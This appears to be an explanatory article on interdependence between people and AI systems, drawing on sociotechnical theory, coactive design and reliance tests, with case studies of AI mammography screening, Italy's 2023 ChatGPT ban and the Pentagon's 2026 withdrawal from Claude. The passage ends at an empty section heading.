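# Interdependence between humans and AI systems in socio-technical systems

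## What it means for people and AI systems to depend on each other

Interdependence between humans and AI systems means that people rely on an AI system to get something done, while the system can't produce useful output unless people feed it data, maintain it, correct it and allow it to run. Most of the vocabulary for describing this comes from studies of British coal mines around 1950 and from later research on robots. A hospital department that reads scans with an AI system is a convenient example for applying these terms.

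The breast radiology department of Capio S:t Göran Hospital in Stockholm screens women for cancer with mammograms, which are breast X-rays. Two radiologists used to read every set of images, but after a trial at the hospital, an AI system replaced one of them. *Risk inventory and mitigation actions for AI in medical imaging* (Gerigoorian, Kloub and colleagues, 2025) describes S:t Göran as the first hospital to do this in population-wide screening. A radiographer takes the images, then the software scores them and a radiologist reads them in parallel. If the score is above a chosen threshold, the case goes to a consensus discussion. If it is below the threshold and the radiologist sees no signs of cancer, the woman gets a letter saying so.

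*The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence*, a scoping review, reports that in the trial one radiologist with the software found 261 cancers and two radiologists found 250. The ratio is 1.04 (95% confidence interval 1.00 to 1.09), which clearly supports the claim that one radiologist with the software does no worse than two radiologists, but barely supports the claim that one does better.

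Before the launch, Gerigoorian and colleagues asked ten members of staff and two outside experts what could go wrong, and condensed the answers into 23 risks. Many of these risks describe dependencies. The software could shut down and delay diagnoses, the IT department might fail to keep it available, and the remaining radiologist would know that no one else was left to catch its mistakes. The list records where people who knew the department expected the new arrangement to be weak.

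### From the coal face to the clinic

A socio-technical system is a set of people, rules and machines that together produce an outcome none of them produces alone. Here the system consists of the radiologists and radiographers, the software, the image archive and the rule that every scan gets two readings, and the outcome is a correct letter sent in time.

The idea came out of British coal mining. In 1951, Eric Trist, a social scientist at the Tavistock Institute in London, and Ken Bamforth, a former miner, published a study of how mechanisation had changed work underground. In *Socio-technical approach*, Trist, Higgin and colleagues later credited that first mining study with starting the practice of treating a production unit as a socio-technical system. *Sociotechnical Systems*, a Talking About Organizations podcast episode on the paper, summarises the change. Under the old "hand-got"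 method, small teams dug coal from short faces and did every task themselves. The mechanised "longwall" method spread the men along a very long face and split the work over three shifts, so no team saw the whole job. Morale suffered, and the miners began fighting and blaming one another.

Trist (1981), in *The evolution of socio-technical systems*, recalls that Bamforth also reported an exception. Miners in a new seam in South Yorkshire had gone back to small, largely self-managing groups that swapped roles and shifts, while using more machinery than the old teams that mined by hand. Productivity was high and absenteeism was low, though absenteeism averaged 20% across the industry. Trist concluded that economic performance and job satisfaction both depend on how well people and equipment fit together, so people and equipment should be studied as a single system.

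This evidence is fairly weak. It comes from a founder of the field looking back after thirty years, and the seam also had better roof control than before, so the way of working was not the only thing that had changed. It still supports the modest claim that work with the machinery could be organised in more than one way, and that the choice mattered. The same holds for scan-reading software. At S:t Göran it replaces a reader, while *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes a German programme in which it assists radiologists who still work in pairs.

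Trist also remarked that hospitals are inherently both socio-technical and psychosocial, meaning that they deal directly with people's hopes and fears as well as with equipment. The concerns of S:t Göran's staff fit this description, because one of the risks for which they proposed the most countermeasures was that radiographers would be unable to answer patients' difficult questions.

### Dependence and interdependence

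*Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014), a robotics paper, defines dependence in terms of capacity. Capacity is everything an entity needs to do an activity competently on its own, including knowledge, skill, and resources such as energy and time. An entity is dependent if it lacks some of the capacity required in a given context. A robot may know how to fetch a soda from the refrigerator and still be dependent because its battery will not last the trip. In hospitals, the scarce resource is usually time. A department of excellent radiologists is dependent in this sense if they have too few hours to read every scan twice.

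Dependence defined this way is a lack in one party and involves no other. Interdependence is the set of relationships through which two or more parties meet each other's required or useful dependencies in a shared activity. Johnson and colleagues argue that the word is often taken too simply to mean mutual dependence, where A needs B and B needs A. Their example of a train shows part of the reason. A cargo car cannot move without an engine, but an engine can move without the car. The engine needs the car only because their shared job is to move cargo, so that half of the dependence would disappear without the job, even if neither machine changed.

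Defining interdependence as mutual need also leaves out cases where neither party needs the other. Johnson and colleagues therefore separate hard dependencies, where a party cannot do the task without the other's contribution, from soft ones, where it can but does better with help. Soft dependencies include a warning to watch one's step or a remark that it has started to rain. Johnson and colleagues have observed, though not measured, that how teams handle soft dependencies is often what distinguishes great teams from good ones.

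Radiologists have a soft dependency on much of the AI they use. Eadicicco (2026), in *This job has become the ultimate case study for why AI won’t*, found that they use it to decide which scans to look at first, improve image quality and help summarise reports, while physicians still make the diagnoses and examine the patients. She also reports that 1,041 of the 1,357 AI-enabled medical devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration are for radiology, though this count doesn't measure how badly any department needs them.

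The dependency is stronger at S:t Göran. The procedure requires two readings of each scan, but only one radiologist reads it, so the software has to provide the second. This dependency comes partly from the procedure. If the health authorities decided that one reading was enough, the software would still be useful but no longer necessary.

Meeting one dependency can create another. Johnson and colleagues give the example of a blind person who uses a guide dog to help with navigation. The person now has to control where the dog goes, a need that exists only because of the dog. Something similar has happened in radiology. Curtis Langlotz, who directs Stanford's centre for AI in medicine and imaging, says in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that detection and triage tools can slow radiology down because someone has to track down every detection and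 work out which ones are false.

S:t Göran found a less obvious dependence while planning. Patients sometimes tell the radiographer about a symptom, and the radiographer makes a note of it. With one radiologist on each case instead of two, there is only one chance to see that note. The hospital planned to have radiographers set a flag in the image archive to send such cases to a special list. Finding a substitute for the second radiologist would therefore make the department depend on radiographers to set the flag.

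### Pooled, sequential and reciprocal patterns

Johnson and colleagues intended these definitions for partners who work closely on one task, and used them to build a method for designing such teams. An older scheme is more useful for looser arrangements. In 1967, the organisation theorist James Thompson distinguished pooled, sequential and reciprocal interdependence by how one unit's output affects another.

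In pooled interdependence, units share a resource but may not deal with each other directly. If ten hospitals run the same detection model, for example, a flaw in it affects all ten, even if they exchange nothing with each other. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, point out that several organisations may well buy the same AI system in healthcare, infrastructure and public safety.

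In sequential interdependence, one party's output is the next party's input, as on an assembly line. At S:t Göran, images go from the mammography machine to the software, whose score helps determine which cases reach the consensus discussion. Problems at one step can therefore affect later ones. The staff noted that new mammography equipment could change the algorithm's performance even if the algorithm itself stayed the same. Similarly, if the threshold is too high, cancers go undetected, and if it is too low, too many healthy women's cases reach the discussion.

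In the reciprocal form, people and AI systems pass work back and forth. Johnson and colleagues describe a 2001 design by the roboticist Terrence Fong in which a robot would ask its operator "Are these rocks?" and use the answer to carry on. If no answer came in time, the robot decided for itself, which made this a soft dependency. The German screening software is a similar medical example. It tags some scans as normal and triggers a "safety net" alert on others. Radiologists spent less time on the scans tagged normal, so the software's output shaped their reading, and they could in turn reject its alerts. The study leaves the question of whether they were right to reject those alerts to follow-up after two to three years.

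Johnson and colleagues consider Thompson's forms of interdependence relevant to human-machine work but too coarse to describe close collaboration. Their own definition is too narrow for some cases, because it presupposes a joint activity, and ten hospitals with the same supplier hardly have one. Describing how AI is used therefore requires both Thompson's forms and Johnson and colleagues' definition.

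### Dependence is not overreliance

Ibrahim and colleagues define overreliance as relying on a language model beyond what its capabilities warrant. Usually, this means accepting a wrong output, but it also includes handing over a decision that the person should have kept. Overreliance differs from trust because it is an act rather than a state of mind. It also differs from dependence, which concerns what a person could do without the system, whether or not the system is right.

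A person can therefore depend on a system without overrelying on it, or the reverse. The radiologist at S:t Göran works in a department that needs its software and may still overrule it each time it errs. Ibrahim and colleagues mention lawyers who filed a court brief containing six citations to cases that a language model had made up. These lawyers overrelied on the tool even though they could have stopped using it at once and lost very little, since lawyers can look up cases without a chatbot.

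However, it is not easy to judge a system well while depending on it. In El Espectador's *La IA no sustituirá a los radiólogos, pero cambiará drásticamente su trabajo*, Langlotz explains that even software that is more reliable than an expert on average will make some mistakes no human would, so the radiologist has to check a long run of correct decisions for the rare wrong one. Doctors can also err by trusting a system too little. Langlotz says they ignore roughly half of the warnings that electronic health records give them, so a hospital could depend on a system whose good advice its staff routinely dismiss.

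Overreliance and dependence require different evidence. When the right answer eventually becomes known, as in cancer diagnosis, researchers can measure overreliance by counting how often people accepted a wrong output. Dependence is hard to see while the system is running, so researchers have to ask what would happen if the system went away and how long people could manage without it. The distinction between optional and obligate reliance is relevant to these questions.

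Ibrahim and colleagues also use the term "overdependence" for a lasting pattern in which people substitute AI for their own judgement and learning. They think that overdependence and overreliance can reinforce each other but that either can arise alone.

### Who depends, and in which direction

Radiology may depend on AI at one level of analysis but not at another. Trist wanted socio-technical studies of the work group, the whole organisation and society. Newcastle University's *Socio-technical theory* lists units of analysis from the individual up to the nation and society.

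An experienced radiologist at S:t Göran can read a mammogram as well today as before the software came, and so does not depend on it for that task. The staff were less sure about future juniors, who would get less practice, and suggested that juniors make their own "shadow assessments". The department does depend on the software if it has planned its rota around one radiologist per scan, because losing the software would leave it short of a reader on every case, however skilled its staff are.

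*How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI in screen-reading* (Hovda, Holen and Hofvind, 2026) reports that BreastScreen Norway invites about 680,000 women every two years and about 75% attend. Two radiologists read each examination independently, so each round involves some 510,000 examinations and just over a million readings. AI would take over about half of those readings if it replaced one reader throughout. This is attractive because Norway and Europe are short of breast radiologists. A Swedish randomised trial of some 80,000 women, also covered in *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence*, measured a 44.3% cut in screen-reading work with AI support. The longer-run effects are conjecture, but if a country handed over half a million readings per round to AI and then trained fewer radiologists, it could become dependent on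 AI even if every radiologist still at work could read perfectly well unaided.

The software at S:t Göran also depends on people. It needs radiographers to take the images, people to choose and adjust its threshold, and an IT department to keep it running. Such software also needs regulators' permission to take over radiologists' work. Semafor's *Hospitals consider replacing some radiologists with AI* (2026) reports that the head of NYC Health + Hospitals, the largest public hospital system in the United States, told a conference that the system could replace "a great deal of radiologists with AI" if regulation allowed. He also said that AI now detects breast cancers better than humans do, but that claim is his own, and he was speaking as an executive with savings in view.

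Johnson and colleagues quote the social psychologists Thibaut and Kelley, who wrote in 1959 that two parties who both depend on a relationship each have some power over the other, which limits how far either can push the other. The limit is weaker when one party needs the relationship more than the other does. A hospital may find it hard to do without its AI vendor, while the vendor could probably withstand losing one hospital, though not all of them.

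Staff at S:t Göran raised the risk of being locked in to their vendor, but Gerigoorian and colleagues report that the department considered it irrelevant in its own case because the AI's output goes into the regular image archive. That reasoning is sound enough for the technical part of the problem, since another product could presumably deliver its results to the same place. It is less convincing for the rest, because the hospital would still have to test a replacement and choose a new threshold for it. The precautions the staff drew up still included being prepared to change providers.

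## Optional and obligate reliance, and how to tell them apart

The staff at S:t Göran wanted to be ready to change providers, but that helps little if the change takes longer than the department can manage without a second reading. Whether a user can do without an AI system therefore depends partly on how long they would be without it. Reliance is optional if the user can do without the system and obligate if they can't. Both terms come from biology, where they describe how much one species needs another.

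Biologists call a relationship that benefits both species a mutualism. Fig wasps pollinate fig trees, and their larvae grow inside the figs. In most cases neither can reproduce without the other, so the mutualism is obligate for both. Many ants guard aphids in return for the sugary liquid that aphids excrete. Most of these ants can live on other food, so the mutualism is optional for them, which biologists usually call "facultative".

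A textbook equation for mutualism reduces the difference to the sign of one number:

dx/dt = x(r − ax + by)

Here x is the size of a population, y is the size of its partner's population, and dx/dt is the rate at which x changes. The growth rate per individual is r when the population is small and has no partner. Each additional individual lowers that rate by a, and each partner raises it by b. If the partner's population is held at y = 10, with a = 1 and b = 0.3, the partner adds 0.3 × 10 = 3 to the rate. The population stops changing when the bracket equals zero, at x = r + 3.

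A species with r = 1 settles at 4 with its partner. If the partner disappears, the population shrinks to 1 and stays there. A species with r = −1 settles at 2 with its partner. Without the partner, deaths exceed births and the bracket is negative at every population size, so the population shrinks towards 0.

Both species get a boost of 3 from their partner, but without it, the species that survives loses 3 individuals while the other loses 2. A large benefit therefore doesn't make a mutualism obligate. A biologist couldn't work out r by counting animals while the partner is present, because a population of 4 may have r = 1 and a boost of 3, or r = −1 and a boost of 5. The biologist could distinguish these cases only by observing the species without its partner.

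How long the partner stays away matters too. Starting from 2, the second species takes about 0.7 units of time to fall to 0.5, which is roughly eight months if the unit is a year. If the partner returns then, the population climbs back to 2. In the equation, x never reaches zero, so a returning partner can always rescue the population. A real population that has become very small may die out before the partner returns.

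### Recovery time against tolerated outage time

Companies and armies have functions that they can't leave undone for long, though they have nothing that corresponds neatly to r and rarely collapse when a piece of software disappears. The tolerated outage time, T, is how long a person or organisation can go without a function before suffering unacceptable harm. The recovery time, R, is how long it takes to restore the function by other means once the AI system is gone. Reliance is obligate if R is longer than T, and optional otherwise.

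To illustrate the test with invented numbers, suppose that women at a department like S:t Göran's can wait three weeks for their letters before the delay becomes unacceptable, and that finding enough radiologist hours for a second reading (R) takes five weeks. Reliance on the software is then obligate. If the hospital agrees in advance with retired radiologists that they will start within a week, R drops to one week and the reliance becomes optional, even though the software finds as many cancers and saves as many hours as before.

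R depends on how much of the function has to be restored. A department that only needs to read the urgent cases can recover sooner than one that has to read them all. A fallback is a tested way to carry on without the AI system, so its recovery time has been measured. Without such a test, R is an estimate that may become too optimistic as staff lose practice.

Whether reliance is optional or obligate also depends on how much notice the provider gives before ending access. If it gives N days' notice and the user starts on a replacement at once, the function is down for R − N days, or not at all if N is at least as long as R. In the invented example, three weeks' notice would cut the interruption from five weeks to two, which the department could tolerate, so its reliance would be optional with that notice but obligate if the provider cut off access overnight.

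As with the two species, the size of the benefit doesn't determine whether reliance is optional or obligate. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quotes a US official who pays for Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and uses it at home. The official claims to do in 20 minutes what would take four hours on government systems, and attributes the difference to features missing from the government's AI portal, such as the ability to build agents. The official's reliance on Claude would still be optional if nobody needed the work in less than four hours. Conversely, a hospital's reliance on a tool that saves it ten minutes a day may be obligate if nothing else can read the hospital's files.

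In *Power and Interdependence* (1977), the political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye drew a similar distinction for countries. Sensitivity is how much and how quickly a change elsewhere hurts a country before it alters its policies, and vulnerability is how much the country still suffers after it adapts. In their example, two countries each import 35% of their oil. A price rise hurts both at first, but if one can shift to domestic sources at moderate cost and the other can't, the second is more vulnerable.

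A drop in output during the first days without an AI system measures sensitivity. The test for obligate reliance is closer to Keohane and Nye's vulnerability, because it concerns what a user can do after adapting. But the test adds a deadline and gives a yes-or-no result, while vulnerability comes in degrees. If an organisation recovers only a day before its limit, its reliance still counts as optional, so it is better to report R and T along with the verdict to show how close the organisation came to the limit.

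### One provider, any AI, or the function itself

R also depends on what is lost. If analysts use one company's model to sort reports and that company withdraws, they can switch to another company's model or sort the reports by hand, and R is the shorter of the two times. If they lose all AI, perhaps because a law forbids it or an outage takes down several providers at once, they can only sort by hand, so recovery can never be quicker than after losing one provider. An organisation may therefore find AI as a whole obligate even though each provider is optional, but if AI as a whole is optional, each provider must be too.

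The organisation also depends on the function itself, and T reflects this dependence. If no one would miss the sorted reports for a year, reliance on whatever sorts them is almost always optional, but if commanders need them every morning, T is measured in hours.

People often confuse these levels. "We can't do without ChatGPT" may mean that no other chatbot will do, that the work needs some chatbot, or only that the work has to get done. Evidence about the first claim is by far the easiest to find, because individual providers sometimes disappear, while AI as a whole hasn't.

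### Italy without ChatGPT

On 31 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and OpenAI cut off users in the country until 28 April. The ban was useful to researchers because it applied to everyone in Italy at the same time, whatever they would have chosen. People normally decide whether and when to start using an AI tool, so users differ from non-users in skill or motivation to begin with.

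Two teams studied the ban's effects on activity on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, with the times recorded automatically. Both used a method called difference-in-differences, comparing the change in Italy with the change in other European countries over the same dates. If activity fell by 10% in Italy and by 4% elsewhere, they would attribute a drop of roughly 6% to the ban. The method assumes that, without the ban, activity in Italy would have changed by the same amount as in the other countries.

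Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, followed more than 8,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria and France for about two weeks. They report that the output of Italian developers fell by around 50% in the first two business days after Italy banned ChatGPT. The 50% figure refers only to the chance that a developer published a release, which is a finished version of a program for others to install, on a given day. That chance averaged 2.4%, and the ban lowered it by 1.2 percentage points. The fall appeared only among developers who listed a company or other organisation on their profile. Even for them, total activity and two other measures of output showed no significant change, and neither did releases over the next three business days. The estimate is also imprecise, since its standard error of 0.5 points is compatible with a fall of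 anywhere from about a tenth to about nine tenths.

Kreitmeir and Raschky also found that more people in Italy searched Google for virtual private networks and used Tor, both of which can get around a block. They think developers probably lost time finding a way around the ban and then returned to normal. If so, the quick recovery shows how fast people regained access to ChatGPT, not how well they worked without it.

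*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) studied the same ban over a longer period. It tracked the public activity of 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal for the eight weeks before the ban, the four weeks of the ban and the four weeks after it. It measured productivity by adding up the projects each developer started, the code changes they submitted and the changes they proposed to other projects. The statistical model compares each developer with their own record at other times and removes week-to-week swings common to all three countries.

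Productivity, measured in contributions per week, fell by 6.4% during the ban. The average Italian developer in the data made 5.92 contributions a week, so the loss comes to about one every two and a half weeks. Skill acquisition, which Bonabi and colleagues measured by counting the programming languages a developer used for the first time, fell by 8.4%. Knowledge sharing, meaning code reviews, problem reports and discussions, rose by 9.6% once access returned.

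The 50% and 6.4% figures therefore measure different things. The first describes a rare event over two days among developers with an affiliation, and the second describes all contributions over four weeks among everyone active. Bonabi and colleagues argue that a window of a few days is too short because software projects go through cycles of design, coding, testing and feedback. This seems right for their measure of all contributions, since losing a tool may well slow next week's code more than today's. But a release planned for Monday can slip to Thursday without anyone producing less over the month.

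The studies disagree more seriously about which users the ban hurt. Bonabi and colleagues found that access to ChatGPT raised productivity most for novices. They also describe a later paper by Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in which less experienced users produced more and better work after losing ChatGPT. That paper compared only the four days on either side of the ban. This short window may again explain part of the difference, but it doesn't obviously explain why the effects go in opposite directions.

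By the test above, the average developer's reliance was optional. Their tolerated outage time is unknown, but the function never stopped, and a developer who keeps up some 94% of their normal output for a month can presumably carry on. But the average can hide developers who were hit much harder, because many of those in the data may never have used ChatGPT. If only one in four did, and the ban affected nobody else, an overall fall of 6.4% would mean a fall of about 26% among users.

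The ban also removed only one provider's product, so developers could still use other AI tools or reach ChatGPT through a virtual private network. Bonabi and colleagues report checks suggesting that neither made much difference to their estimates. This is in slight tension with the rise in circumvention that Kreitmeir and Raschky measured, but that rise was among Italian internet users generally and may not have involved many programmers. Either way, the studies can't show how developers would have fared without any AI.

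Both studies cover ChatGPT four months after its launch, when few users had had time to reorganise their work around it. Bonabi and colleagues note that GitHub Copilot, a specialised coding assistant, could then only complete blocks of code. Someone who has since built a series of automated tasks on one model would have much more to rebuild, so the effect of a similar ban in 2026 could be far larger than 6.4%. A withdrawal in 2026 gives some idea of what such rebuilding involves, although no one has published a comparable measurement of its effect.

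### The Pentagon without Claude

According to a Reuters report carried by Military Times, Claude was the first AI model approved for classified US military networks. It became part of Palantir's Maven Smart System, which supplies intelligence analysis and helps with weapons targeting. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons.

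On 27 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label normally reserved for firms linked to foreign adversaries. He claimed that a six-month phase-out would allow "a seamless transition" to another service (Fortune, 2026). The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February. Hegseth issued the formal determination on 3 March, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

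CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* reports that the department's chief information officer then gave commanders 180 days, in a memo of 6 March, to remove Anthropic's products, including from systems for nuclear weapons and missile defence. She would consider exemptions only for mission-critical work "where no viable alternative exists". She was in effect asking commanders to identify obligate reliance, although she did not specify how soon an alternative had to be ready.

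Forecasts of how hard the removal would be varied widely. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, expected minimal disruption because the department had already begun to adopt other AI systems, MeriTalk reports. But Cameron Stanley, its chief digital and AI officer, said in mid-March that it would take more than a month just to start moving off the products used in operations against Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

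The longest estimate came from Joe Saunders, chief executive of the contractor RunSafe Security, who told Reuters that certifying a replacement system for military use could take 12 to 18 months. If that had been true for everything Claude did, six months' notice would have left a gap of six to twelve months. But this was one executive's estimate, and another contractor in the same report spoke only of months.

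Certification was one of several causes of delay. Maven contained prompts and workflows that people had built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and one of Reuters' sources said Palantir would have to replace the model and rebuild parts of its software. Scientific American adds that staff would have to remove each integration separately, and that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon takes months. It also says that each model makes different kinds of errors, so users who have learned to spot Claude's would have to learn those of its replacement. A recovery timetable that ends when the new model goes live would leave out the time this takes.

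An official told Reuters that some staff had gone back to older tools, in some cases using Microsoft Excel to search large datasets for information, a job Claude had previously done. Others were "slow-rolling" the replacement because they were still building workflows with Claude, and a chief information officer at one federal agency planned to do the same in the hope of a settlement. Because some of the delay was deliberate, the time taken to remove Claude is a poor measure of how long the removal needed to take.

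Replacements arrived over the summer. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, reports that two more models joined Google's on GenAI.mil, the department's AI portal for unclassified work, on 31 August. Michael told reporters on 10 September that about 90% of the work on classified systems had moved off Claude, that the Maven work had moved "months ago", and that the rest would follow by the end of the month.

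On 5 October the Pentagon told the BBC that it "has ceased the use of Anthropic products". The BBC's report, republished in full by MyJoyOnline as *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, also cites several people who said the department had still been using Claude the week before, in intelligence work and in operations against Iran. They said it had used Claude through Maven, among other routes, which is hard to reconcile with Michael's account unless they meant an earlier period. A Pentagon spokesperson also confirmed to MeriTalk, for *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI After Court Upholds Supply Chain Risk*, that the department had stopped.

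If the claim is accurate, the removal took 220 days from Hegseth's announcement, finishing more than five weeks after his deadline but much sooner than 12 to 18 months. The BBC found no explanation for the delay. Lauren Kahn, a former US defence official at Georgetown University, took it as a sign that such models "are not just plug and play". It is harder to say whether disruption was minimal. Michael says that Maven's users prefer newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and find Grok, xAI's model, faster than both. In the spring, a contractor had told Reuters that Claude was the best model and that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same query. Neither man was neutral, and no published test compares the work before and after the removal.

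The ending may not be final either. A federal appeals court upheld the designation on 25 September (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026), after a court in California had struck down a separate one in August. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed this on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later Michael gave CNBC a narrower account of the withdrawal. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him secondhand as saying that the Pentagon doesn't use Claude for "war activities", supply chain activities or the things Anthropic refuses to do. This would leave room for other uses, though he may have been speaking loosely.

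### When other AI takes over

The Pentagon's case is mainly evidence about dependence on one provider. Given seven months, a very large organisation with slow procurement apparently replaced a model that its staff liked and had built into a central system. Its reliance on Claude was probably optional for a planned withdrawal, though outsiders cannot check how well the replacements do the same work.

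A sudden withdrawal would have been different, but none took place. The department kept using Claude during a war while it prepared the alternatives. Stanley's estimate implies that in March it needed more than a month to put another model into the Iran operations. If commanders could wait only days for the analysis, their reliance on Claude was obligate at that point unless analysts could have done enough of it by hand. This is conjecture, since neither figure for manual analysis is public, but the department kept using a product it had declared a security risk, which suggests that the quick alternatives weren't attractive.

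Michael now says the Pentagon was wrong to rely on a single model, and that this would have been a mistake even without a dispute, because a provider can also fall behind its competitors. Fortune (2026) reports that Lockheed Martin, a Pentagon contractor, expected minimal effects from losing Claude because it didn't depend on any single supplier of language models. This is the company's own forecast, but the reasoning is sound if the other models were already approved and working in the same tasks. A second contract shortens the recovery time much less if certification and integration have yet to begin.

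Having several providers doesn't show that an organisation could manage without AI. The only hint that the Pentagon could is the staff who went back to Excel, and Reuters doesn't say how much slower they were or whether anyone had to drop the work. The department's dependence on AI in general may even have grown while it was ending its reliance on Claude. One official told Vincent that his team may not bring him a product unless they have run it through AI at least once. He wants to force people to learn a new skill, which is reasonable, but no one is timing how long the work takes without AI. To find out whether its reliance on any AI is obligate, the Pentagon would have to run an exercise in which a unit works without any models for a week or two, and see which work is finished on time.

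## How people and machines share a task

Running an exercise without AI would show which work stops, but designers can look for dependencies earlier by going through a task step by step and noting which people or machines could do each part. Johnson and colleagues developed a method for this from their definitions of dependence and interdependence.

### Planning for interdependence

Much early research on robots and software agents aimed to replace people, so designers had little reason to think about cooperation. Where people stayed involved, engineers usually split the task and gave each part to a person or a machine. Later systems could reassign parts during the work, an approach called "adjustable autonomy", among other names. Johnson and colleagues worked on such systems for years and found it hard to decide what to reassign and when, because changing what the machine does alone can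 unpredictably affect everyone else's work.

Some researchers argue that designers should plan for interdependence as well as autonomy. A coding agent that works unaided for six hours is more autonomous than one that stops every half hour to ask a question. But if the first agent hands over 4,000 changed lines without notes, the engineer who has to approve them may lose more time than the agent saved.

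An AI agent and an engineer who share a task must be able to follow and influence each other's work. Johnson and colleagues name three requirements for this that apply to both parties. One is observability, which means that each party can see the relevant parts of the other's status and knowledge. For example, the engineer needs to see which files the agent has changed, and the agent needs a record of what the engineer has already tried.

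Predictability means that each party acts regularly enough for the other to plan around it. The engineer can leave the desk if the agent always asks before deleting data, and the agent can wait for an answer if the engineer reliably replies within ten minutes. Directability means that each can influence what the other does through orders, suggestions or warnings. The engineer can stop the agent, and the agent can send the engineer to look at a failing test.

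Designers should provide only as much of each as the shared work needs. If an agent reported every file it opened, the engineer would soon stop reading the reports.

### The interdependence analysis table

A designer fills in an interdependence analysis table to find out what the shared work needs. The first column splits the task into steps, and the second lists the capacities each step requires. The other columns describe several possible team arrangements. Each arrangement has one performer, who carries out the step, and one or more supporters, and the performer varies between arrangements. The designer then colours each cell, with one colour key for performers and another for supporters.

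| Colour | Performer | Supporter |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Can do the step alone | Can make the work more efficient |
| Yellow | Can do it, but not reliably | Can make the result more reliable |
| Orange | Has some of the capacity, but not enough | Has to supply what is missing |
| Red | Has none of the capacity | Can't help |

If a load weighs more than 50 pounds, a robot that can lift only 50 is marked orange as the performer, and a person who could take the rest of the weight is marked orange as a supporter. Green is easy to misread in a supporter's column, where it means only that help would save time or effort.

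Suppose that an online shop has begun to charge some customers twice and can tolerate the fault for an hour. An AI agent, an engineer and a tester have to repair it. With invented ratings, their table might look like this:

| Step | Capacity needed | Agent performs | Engineer supports | Tester supports | Engineer performs | Agent supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search the logs | Read millions of entries within the hour | Green | Green | Red | Orange | Orange |
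| Write the repair | Program, and know the pricing rules | Yellow | Yellow | Red | Green | Green |
| Test the repair | Run automated tests and buy something with a real card | Orange | Orange | Orange | Green | Green |
| Release the repair | Have permission to change the live site | Red | Orange | Red | Green | Red |

When the agent writes the repair, its cell is yellow because it sometimes writes code that stops the double charge but gets the price wrong. An engineer who knows the pricing rules can catch that mistake, so the engineer's cell is yellow too. The agent's dependency on the engineer is soft, since it can write a repair without the engineer.

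Testing involves a hard dependency. The agent can run the automated tests but can't buy anything with a real card, so the engineer or the tester has to make the purchase. Only the engineer has permission to release the repair, so the fault remains if the engineer is asleep. Johnson and colleagues' colour scheme doesn't mark single points of failure, but a designer can find one by checking each row for a necessary capacity that only one party can supply.

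The first row has another single point of failure. The engineer can't read millions of log entries within the hour and needs the agent to do it. If no other tool can search the logs in time, the team's reliance on the agent is obligate. Looking at the columns where a person is the performer is therefore a quick way to check whether a team has a fallback for its AI system, though the colours are only the designer's judgement and don't replace a test.

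Each relationship the designer decides to support creates specific requirements. For the engineer to catch wrong prices, the agent must show the proposed change (observability), reliably wait for a reply (predictability) and accept a correction (directability). Fong's robot met similar requirements by sending a picture of the rock in its way and a yes-or-no question to its operator's handheld computer.

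The designer also has to go back to the table after each change. If the shop lets the agent release its own repairs, the engineer is no longer a single point of failure, but nobody has to look at the code before customers use it.

### The DARPA Virtual Robotics Challenge

Johnson and colleagues faced a similar problem while preparing for the Virtual Robotics Challenge, which DARPA, the US military's research agency, held in 2013. Each team remotely operated a simulated humanoid robot in three tasks: driving a car past obstacles, connecting a hose to a spigot and opening the valve, and crossing mud, hills and debris. Teams attempted five versions of each task, with 30 minutes per attempt and a connection delay of at least half a second. DARPA restricted bandwidth to encourage autonomous solutions, but Johnson and colleagues accepted a penalty for using more so that the operator could stay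 closely involved.

For the hose task, the team first tried to automate the grasp by recording a successful sequence of movements and playing it back, but this kept failing. The robot couldn't verify its own grasp, as the team's table had indicated, and the operator had no chance to check it during playback. The team then let the operator step through the sequence and change, repeat or skip any movement. Over the five hose runs in the competition, half of the 50 recorded sequences needed no intervention. Eight failed to achieve their purpose, but the team recovered each time.

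The team won with 52 of 60 points. Worcester Polytechnic Institute came second with 39, although each team's robot fell 12 times. Johnson and colleagues see the winning score as a sign of resilience, because their system often failed, but the operator could usually find another way to finish.

This is weak evidence for the method. The teams also differed in skill, software and probably money, and nobody tested the winning team without the table. Johnson and colleagues concede that a creative designer could have come up with the same features unaided. They were also judging their own method, and a team that used it and finished poorly might never have written about it. The hose runs are better evidence for the narrower claim that an operator who can intervene makes an unreliable robot more useful.

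*Interdependence design principles in practice* (2022), from the same institute, goes further and recommends designing all work as joint work. It describes a software format for doing so and demonstrates it with teams of aerial and ground vehicles playing capture-the-flag. The advice is sensible for robots that often get stuck, but more questionable when the machine already does a step better than the person who would help with it.

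### When a pair beats its better member

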